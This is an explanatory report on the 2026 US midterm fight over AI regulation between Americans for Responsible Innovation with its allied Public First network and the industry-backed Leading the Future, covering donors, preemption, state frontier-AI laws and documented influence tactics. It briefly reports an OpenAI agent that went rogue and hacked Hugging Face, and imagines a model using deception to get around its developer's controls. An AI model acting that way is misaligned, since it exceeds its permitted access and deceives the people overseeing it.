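# Americans for Responsible Innovation and Leading the Future: the 2026 election contest over AI regulation

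## Who are the two sides, and who pays for them?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a Washington advocacy group that wants binding safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI). Leading the Future (LTF) is a network of political committees that wants light federal rules on AI in place of the laws that states have begun to pass. This disagreement became an election contest in 2026, when LTF and a rival network called Public First spent tens of millions of dollars for and against candidates for Congress before the midterm elections of 3 November.

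ARI spent very little on elections. Almost all of the Carson side's election money went through Public First, which ARI's president, Brad Carson, co-founded. The two sides disagree most sharply over preemption, that is, whether federal law should override state laws on AI.

### The legal vehicles

American law sets different rules for political money depending on what kind of organisation spends it. A traditional political action committee, or PAC, collects capped donations (at most $5,000 per person per year) and may give capped amounts directly to candidates. A super PAC may raise and spend without limit but may not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explained when LTF launched. It mostly buys advertising. Such spending is legally called an independent expenditure, which means money spent for or against a named candidate without coordination with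 any campaign. PACs and super PACs both report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

A 501(c)(4), named for a paragraph of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work. It usually does not have to name its donors. It may also give money to a super PAC, which reports the nonprofit as the donor rather than the people who fund it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) traces the growth of this kind of spending to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. Both AI networks include a 501(c)(4), so any account of their finances must rely partly on filings and partly on what the networks say about themselves.

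### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Carson, a Democrat, represented an Oklahoma district in the House from 2001 to 2005 and later held senior posts at the Pentagon. His co-founder, Eric Gastfriend, had started a health technology company. They set up ARI in late 2023 and launched it on 6 March 2024. Their launch statement, *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024), listed national security, current harms such as algorithmic bias, and "emerging risks" that could grow as AI improves. Carson was then president of the University of Tulsa, a job he left in May 2025 to concentrate on ARI.

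The group lobbies, organises letters and commissions polls. In a disclosure to Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses for July to September of that year. Its two in-house lobbyists had between them worked for two senators, two Senate committees and the White House budget office. Press coverage collected in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *In the News* describes some of its work in 2026. In June it helped organise a letter in which more than 200 state lawmakers opposed preemption. In July it published a poll on data centres and asked for a federal investigation of OpenAI after one of the company's AI agents went rogue and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. In August it published its own framework for governing AI.

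Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to disclose its donors, but it names some of them. Its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) and a few individuals, including ARI's two founders. The group takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States. It does not publish amounts, and the available figures are second-hand. Lucido Data's *AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LTD* shows revenue of $502,000 in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024. Impala, another aggregator of nonprofit records, lists a 2024 grant of more than $2.9 million from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. If both 2024 figures are right and cover the same year, that fund supplied over half of ARI's income.

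ARI does have a small, traditional political committee. ARI PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the committee took in $163,343 and spent $109,277 in the year up to 3 June. It gave $107,000 of that to candidates and other committees, and spent nothing on independent expenditures. In May and early June it gave $1,000 each to Suzanne Bonamici, a House Democrat from Oregon, and Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio. Its donors in those weeks included an employee of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. ARI refuses corporate money, but its PAC evidently accepts personal gifts from people who work at AI companies.

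### Leading the Future

LTF grew out of talks between Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, chief global affairs officer at OpenAI. It went public in late August 2025. In its launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), LTF presented itself as a coalition of leading AI companies and said it aimed to be "the political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry."

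The two leaders of Leading the Future (LTF) come from opposite parties. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and founded Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm. Josh Vlasto worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. They described LTF as a "counterforce" to people who want to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*).

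The network's structure follows the same two-party plan. The main super PAC collects the large donations and passes money to American Mission, which works in Republican races, and Think Big, which works in Democratic ones. In the first quarter of 2026 it gave $5 million to each of them and $3 million to a state-level committee in Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. In the second quarter it gave American Mission and Think Big $10 million each, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes its job as issue advertising for the industry's legislative aims, above all for federal rather than state regulation.

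LTF copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and some of the same people were involved. Lehane had helped to launch Fairshake, Vlasto was its spokesman, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its largest donors. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the industry first builds up a very large fund, then spends heavily against candidates who favour rules it dislikes and supports friends and possible friends in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million opposing Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of crypto. Sledge estimates its total spending that year in the "tens of millions", while an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, gives a figure of $200 million.

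The method works partly by deterrence. A legislator who watches a colleague lose under millions of dollars of advertising may decide to leave the subject alone, and the fund then gets its way without spending anything in that legislator's race. The fund also needs allies in both parties, because either may control the next Congress. Gizmodo noted the White House's "chagrin" at an AI industry fund that would help Democrats, even though LTF's positions were close to those of David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI. By spring 2026 Sacks was backing a different group, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

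### Public First

In November 2025, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, launched a network to oppose LTF. Its structure is much like LTF's, with a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, at the centre and three super PACs around it: Jobs and Democracy for Democratic races, Defending Our Values for Republican ones, and Public First, which works with both parties. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* quotes Carson's launch statement, in which he promised a coalition that would guard against risks to "our children, jobs, national security, and humanity."

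ARI and Public First are separate organisations, though they share Carson and a general outlook. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million, roughly ninety times what ARI PAC spent in the first five months of the year.

Carson also speaks differently in his two roles. At Public First he attacks the other side's election money directly, and in June 2026 he announced that "the project to counter anti-regulatory voices in our democracy is winning." At ARI he is less direct. When the group announced a dozen new staff to lobby in the states in September 2026, Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative* quoted him on unnamed "industry actors" who "are investing heavily and moving fast." The announcement does not mention LTF. ARI has responded to LTF by hiring people who can make its case to state legislators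 before industry lobbyists do.

### Pledges, receipts and donors

Both networks quote totals larger than the public filings confirm. LTF started with an announced $100 million, and by April 2026 it claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. But its main super PAC had reported only $75 million in receipts by 30 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). LTF has an obvious reason to publicise the largest total it can, because it works partly by deterrence.

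Nearly all of that $75 million came from two sources. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, pledged $50 million at the start, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The full amount has since arrived, but Axios attributes the latest $25 million to the firm and the founders together, so it is hard to separate personal money from company money. The other source is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, who each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to FEC records cited by Gizmodo. Other early backers, including the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity, cannot have added much to the main super PAC, because these two sources already account for its rounded total.

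LTF had announced $50 million from the Brockmans, half of it due in early 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the second payment never came, and that in June Brockman told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that LTF had "become so much of a distraction for people here." Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published a statement that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI." Brockman has always described the gifts as personal. The money was the couple's own, although Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, took part in the talks that led to LTF.

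The missing $25 million would explain at most part of the $65 million gap between LTF's announced total and its main super PAC's receipts. The rest may have gone to Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors, or may be other unpaid pledges, but the filings don't show which.

The largest known donor on the other side is the AI company Anthropic, which gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated the gift as election money. But when Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million on 21 July, it stated that Public First Action could not spend either donation on helping or defeating candidates at any level of government.

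The condition limits Public First less than it appears to. In April, Carson said Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash, of which Anthropic could have supplied at most $20 million. That left more than $30 million from other sources that the nonprofit could send to Jobs and Democracy. Public First can also use Anthropic's gift to pay for its public education work, which frees more of its other donors' money for elections.

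Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May 2026, with no such restriction. The Washington Examiner found that five other Anthropic employees together gave it more than $2 million. These sums are small beside the $80 million that Public First Action says it has raised. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million had come in during the last ten days of June, none of it from Anthropic. Most of the $80 million therefore came from donors whom the group has not named.

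| Donor | Recipient | Amount and date | Kind of money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm | LTF | $50 million, 2025 and early 2026 | Received; personal and company | Stan |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | LTF | $25 million, 2025 | Received; personal | Gizmodo |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | LTF | $25 million, due early 2026 | Pledged, never paid | Stan |
| All donors | LTF and affiliates | Over $140 million, by April 2026 | LTF's own announced total | Axios |
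| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million, February 2026 | Company; no election use | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million, July 2026 | Company; no election use | Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | Public First super PAC | $1 million, May 2026 | Received; personal | Washington Examiner |
| All donors | Public First Action | Over $80 million, by 30 June 2026 | The group's own announced total | Axios |

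LTF's lead over the Public First network is proportionally much larger in cash held than in announced totals. At the end of June, LTF's main super PAC held about $31 million, and the three Public First super PACs held roughly $2 million between them. Anthropic's July gift would bring Public First Action's announced total to about $100 million, compared with LTF's $140 million.

The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on money in politics, sees less difference between the two sides than they see themselves. It counts more than $180 million in political giving by AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the midterms, and groups Anthropic with Andreessen Horowitz as "Big AI". This is a fair description of the known donors, since the largest named givers on both sides have a stake in AI companies. It may not apply to Public First's unnamed donors, who might not work in the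 industry.

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC founded by Democratic organisers, joined Carson's side in the summer. It launched on 18 June 2026 with $5 million from tech workers and labour unions, according to *Guardrails Alliance Challenges Leading the Future in AI Regulation Politics* (Miller, 2026), but its filing showed less than $400,000 in cash at the end of that month. In July some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the group, which opposes Leading the Future, a fund their own company's president had helped create. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the group was targeting both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts.

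## What does each side want the law to be, and how strong is its case?

Both camps say they want Congress to pass a law on AI, but they disagree about whether states could go further. LTF wants the law to be a ceiling, which would stop states from setting stricter rules. ARI wants a floor, a minimum that states could exceed, with safety standards that the government writes and enforces.

### Leading the Future's position

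When LTF launched, it promised in a statement that Georgia CEO reprinted to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States. It did not mention preemption. Three months later, on 24 November 2025, LTF and its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, said there was "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach.

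LTF's main arguments are that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation, that China would gain from this, and that Americans would lose jobs. One of its ads against the co-author of the RAISE Act, New York's law on large AI developers, claimed that the act "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules" and would cost New York jobs (The Hill, 2026). The jobs argument is the weakest. The act makes a few very large companies publish safety plans and report incidents, and it is hard to see how that would cost many New Yorkers their jobs.

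LTF does not oppose all regulation. In May 2026 it endorsed three Democrats who had each said AI needs rules, and its co-leader Josh Vlasto told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that such candidates would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework." But he did not name anything the framework should require of developers, so LTF's position is hard to compare with ARI's, which is much more detailed.

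### ARI's position, and Public First's

ARI set out its demands by criticising a law that it partly likes. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls this a good first step and then lists four gaps:

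- Nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments.
- The law sets no minimum for those commitments, so a company could publish a plan to do almost nothing.
- Congress can take years to amend a statute, so a federal agency would need the power to update the rules.
- A developer that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it, and the government would need emergency powers to respond.

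ARI's position on preemption has hardened. In July 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) wrote that preemption could work if Congress passed "meaningful guardrails" to replace the state laws. On 16 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, among them Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a floor that leaves states free to do more. The groups left a little room for a deal, because they objected to trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards rather than to any trade at all.

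ARI also supports export controls on advanced chips, and in May 2026 it called for safety review as a condition of government contracts.

Public First takes a similar position in more general terms. Carson told CNBC, in an interview republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, that developers "can't just release them into the wild with no government concern." *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Public First Action announced a $15 million project in July to build support for safeguards among Republicans.

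ARI differs more clearly from Anthropic, Public First Action's largest known donor. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before the House, and that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today.

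### The preemption fight, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Senate rules limit what such a bill may contain, so the committee made compliance a condition for states to receive federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes. The committee defended the plan by warning of an "unworkable patchwork" and of losing the AI race to China, arguments that LTF later took up.

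The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, which ARI had opposed. The administration's AI Action Plan soon endorsed a more limited version, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Prominent Republicans were among those who opposed preemption that autumn. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called it "a subsidy to Big Tech", and nearly three dozen state attorneys general wrote to Congress against it, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

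On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in favour of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order also told officials to draft recommendations for Congress, as the National Governors Association's *In Summary* explains. The White House released the recommendations on 20 March 2026. They asked Congress to preempt state laws and to create no "new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as quoted in ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026), and to rely instead on existing agencies and industry-led standards. This is the federal proposal closest to what LTF has described. Carson called it "Mad Max for the AI industry", according to MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*.

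The debate changed in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a marked shift among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It combined twice-yearly audits of the leading developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

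ARI campaigned against the freeze in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Its *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* reports that the group and its allies gathered thousands of petitions from voters there. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI (the most advanced models) proposed so far, but still considered it harmful on balance because of its preemption clause.

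Obernolte and Trahan tried again on 23 July with the narrower FRONTIER Act. It had three sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but mostly let states keep regulating how people use AI, as Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains.

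AI legislation then stalled in Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Senate proposals ranged from a "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence, but senators expected none of them to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

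According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
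| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before any advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." This is a gain for ARI's side, but these are only proposals. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. That bill also lacks the binding standards ARI demanded in September.

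### Is there a patchwork?

Three states have passed very similar laws on frontier developers. The table draws mainly on KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

| Law | In force from | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Independent audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
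| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Suppose that in 2028 a large developer discovers on a Monday morning that one of its models has used deception to get around the company's controls. The company has until Thursday morning to tell New York and Illinois, and 15 days to tell California. It can meet every deadline by sending all three states a full report by Thursday, but it has to report 12 days sooner, and to more offices, than under California's law alone. If anyone is in imminent danger, all three states require notice within 24 hours.

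The audit is a bigger addition. Each year the developer must hire an outside firm to check whether it followed its own published safety framework, and must publish a summary and a redacted report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an audit, so the company would pay for only one. The first audits are more than a year away, and nobody knows their price. But the requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If an audit cost $5 million, a figure chosen for illustration, that would be less than 1% of such a company's revenue.

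The size thresholds also weaken the argument about small firms. In Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), supporters of temporary preemption argue that large companies can afford to comply with differing state rules while startups cannot. That is plausible for state AI laws in general, but not for these three, which cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserve their heaviest duties for those above the revenue threshold. KPMG estimates that only a few companies may qualify today, though it expects the number to rise by 2030, perhaps quickly.

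The Great American AI Act would have done little for most startups, because they are much more likely to sell a chatbot than to train a frontier model. The act could have overridden all three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, but it would have left many other laws in place, including state laws on chatbots.

Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether to call the state laws a "patchwork". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that New York's RAISE Act "harmonizes directly" with California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated changes for that purpose before signing it. ARI had praised the earlier version, which prohibited companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes that some differences remain, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,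 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork". So far the laws differ mostly in degree, and a company can satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule on each point. It could no longer do so if one state required something that another forbade.

A better argument for preemption than cost is that if companies follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, that state makes policy for the whole country, though people elsewhere never voted for its legislators. Tech Policy Press' *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* makes this argument. The example above supports it, since an Illinois audit would examine how a California company builds models for users in all fifty states.

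This supports a national standard, but not necessarily one that bars stricter state laws, and certainly not one that bars them while requiring little itself. Congress could remove some of the duplication without preemption, because all three state laws let a developer follow federal incident-reporting rules instead if those rules are at least as strict. But *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework must preempt state laws to be useful. A federal minimum would still leave each state free to add an audit or a shorter deadline.

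### Would state laws help China?

A Lawfare article gives the security version of this argument. AI tools have made bioweapons easier to develop, and rivals are building AI into their weapons, so a country with second-rate AI would struggle to defend itself. State laws that slow American developers would then affect the whole country's security.

The risk is serious, but these state laws are a weak example of it. They require developers to publish plans, report incidents and, in Illinois, submit to an audit. None requires state approval before a company trains or releases a model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes this fast.

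The China argument is stronger against licensing or limits on how fast capabilities may grow. But those ideas are in the federal bills, and a federal licence would delay a release just as much as a state one. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The China argument is therefore a case against slow or heavy rules at any level of government. To make it a case for preemption, LTF would have to show that states are more likely than Congress to write such rules.

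LTF's best reply is that delay is a national security decision, which state legislators are badly placed to make. ARI can answer that the United States has other ways to stay ahead of China, such as export controls on chips, which aim to slow China's developers without removing safety duties from American ones.

### Must states act because Congress has not?

*AI needs rules and states can't be forced to wait*, a 2026 opinion article in Gulf Today, makes the states' case that Congress has passed no meaningful AI law, so blocking the states would leave nobody regulating AI. State legislators from both parties agree. Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, told Pluribus News that America would win on AI "by earning public trust, not by steamrolling statehouses" (*Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*).

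Supporters of a single framework reply in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines, and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." This is only partly right about the frontier laws, because anyone in the country can read a safety framework that California makes a company publish. But a state cannot run a national emergency response, and ARI listed the lack of one among SB 53's gaps. Both sides therefore have good reasons to want a federal law.

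The states' premise still holds for Congress, but less well for the federal government as a whole. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline is a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. But a later president could drop the federal requirement more easily than Illinois could repeal a statute.

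### What do voters want?

Both camps claim the public's support. Leamer cited demand for a uniform approach, while Carson said in a statement quoted by Built In that polls consistently show "overwhelming voter support for guardrails." Both could be right, since a voter can want strict rules that are the same everywhere.

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*. This is the best-known figure from the midterms, but it does not show whether voters wanted stricter or lighter rules, because the question measured only how much the subject mattered to them. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many towns were fighting over for local reasons.

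A poll by the news site Transformer, published in December, comes closer to the question of regulation, finding that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. This weakens LTF's case for light rules, but the poll does not show whether voters would rather have Congress or their own state slow AI down.

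## What has each side accused the other of, and what is documented?

Watchdog groups and journalists have made most of the accusations against LTF. In the best-known attack on the other side, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, criticized the donors behind groups like ARI. The charges against LTF are mostly about deceptive methods, and some of the evidence is strong, while those against ARI and Public First are mostly about motives, which are much harder to prove.

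### Payments through new companies

In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC about LTF's super PACs. It alleged that they hid whom they were really paying by sending money through shell companies, with American Mission using Summit Ridge Media Group and Think Big using Lantern Production Consultants. Sledge puts the amount sent through these companies at more than $30 million, which would be most of what the network had spent on races by late October.

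A super PAC must report whom it pays, how much, when and for what. Suppose Think Big wants a television campaign that costs $1 million (the figures here are invented):

1. Think Big pays Lantern $1 million and reports that payment to the FEC.
2. Lantern pays $100,000 to a firm that makes the ad and $900,000 to a firm that buys the airtime.
3. Lantern is not a political committee, so it reports nothing, and the two firms that did the work appear in no filing.

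The public can still see how much Think Big spent and which candidate it helped or attacked, but not whether the work went to a firm that LTF's leaders have a stake in or to one that also works for the candidate. A firm shared with the candidate might point to illegal coordination.

Campaigns often hire an agency that then pays others, and their filings usually list only the payment to the agency. The complaint therefore depends on whether Summit Ridge and Lantern did any real work themselves. The same group, Campaign Legal Center, made a similar argument in *Pop-Up Super PAC Illegally Concealed Political Ad Spending, CLC Alleges* (2026) about another committee, a super PAC that was less than three weeks old and had reported paying over $2.4 million to two newly formed companies.

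The charge against LTF remains an allegation, and the FEC may take years to decide on it. The commission needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported in May that it had lacked them for more than a year and had a backlog of hundreds of cases. The complainant has faced delays before. It accused Trump's 2020 campaign of hiding hundreds of millions of dollars in payments behind two firms, and was still pursuing that case in court two years after the election (Campaign Legal Center, 2022).

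### Paid influencers

The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of Build American AI's influencer campaign when someone offered her money to join it. In May 2026 she reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to say that China's progress in AI threatens Americans. In her account, quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, an employee of SM4, the agency running the campaign, described its aims. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the influencers were to mention jobs, data privacy and national security.

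This charge is the best documented, because Lorenz received an offer herself and SM4 was working for LTF's nonprofit. It is less clear how many influencers accepted or how many hid the payment. *ICYMI* (2026), a statement from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, called the ads undisclosed and said the campaign had courted "left-of-center" influencers.

In November, a larger investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share articles favourable to the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers", a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. The link to LTF is weaker here. One post was labelled as an ad and named Build American AI, while other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, the group Sacks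 backs.

Build American AI has also boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, it spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on the ads that recruited them, or a little over a dollar each. Plenty of advocacy groups recruit this way, but the total reflects Build American AI's advertising budget more than how strongly its supporters feel.

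Groups that warn about AI buy this kind of publicity too. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who Is Making Us Anxious About AI?"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes an $8 million advertising campaign by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of AI's dangers. One of the ads showed a mother talking about her child's suicide. The article also reports that an unnamed lobbying group offered the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder money to deliver a finished script saying that AI would destroy humanity, and that she refused. The Future of Life Institute is separate from ARI and Public First, and nobody can tie the Hossenfelder offer to either of them because the lobbying group would not say who was paying.

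### The @JonathanDoomer account

In June 2026 Lorenz and the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, @JonathanDoomer, pretended to be one of them. It answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The account also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems.

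Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy, which is closer to an admission than a denial. In July, Politico described @JonathanDoomer as a "strawman for the arguments LTF felt the other side was making". The accounts' connection to LTF's nonprofit is therefore well supported, though it is unclear who approved the posts.

The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* goes too far in its title. The rifle post is menacing but doesn't clearly call for violence, and the dryer lint reads like parody. The group also says that LTF co-leader Josh Vlasto and OpenAI executive Jason Kwon helped spread the account network's posts, but sharing them would not show that either man knew who ran the accounts.

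The episode is still serious because people associated with LTF had blamed AI critics' inflammatory language for the attacks on Altman, and here some of that language came from an account linked to their own side.

### The Wire by Acutus

The evidence about The Wire by Acutus, an automated news site, shows how the site worked more clearly than who was behind it. In April 2026, Tyler Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* described an email to Encode, an AI policy group, from a reporter called Michael Chen, who asked for a written interview. Chen almost certainly did not exist. *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, by PauseAI, describes a similar email that PauseAI received in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

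Johnston, who works for the Midas Project, ran all 94 of the site's articles through an AI detector, which flagged 69% as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's public code is stronger evidence. It contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and instructions for an "AI interviewer". The site's records also showed that editing a typical article took less than a minute.

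Johnston connected the site to LTF through a chain of business relationships. Only four posts on X linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Novus listed Targeted Victory, the firm of LTF co-leader Zac Moffatt, as a client. These relationships make a connection plausible, but Futurism rightly called the evidence "not a smoking gun".

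LTF's reply was better evidence than the chain. LTF said that it had not known of the site, that a third-party vendor appeared to have used it "without our knowledge", and that it had dropped the vendor. So one of LTF's contractors apparently used Acutus, but the evidence doesn't show that LTF asked for this or knew about it. The site's contents fit that account fairly well. Only about 15% of the articles concerned AI, and many of the others helped drug companies, the crypto industry or Republican Senate candidates, which looks more like the work of a public relations firm serving several clients. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reported in August that the site had published nothing since the story broke.

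Johnston is not a neutral observer, and says an anonymous account run by the same political operation targeted him personally. But much of his evidence comes from web pages that anyone could check.

### Do the networks serve OpenAI and Anthropic?

Critics say LTF acts on OpenAI's behalf while letting the company deny it. OpenAI told WIRED that it had "not provided funding or any other support" to LTF or Build American AI. But in June, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text to a Transformer reporter, and OpenAI denied it again. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who helped set up LTF, says he has no part in its daily decisions.

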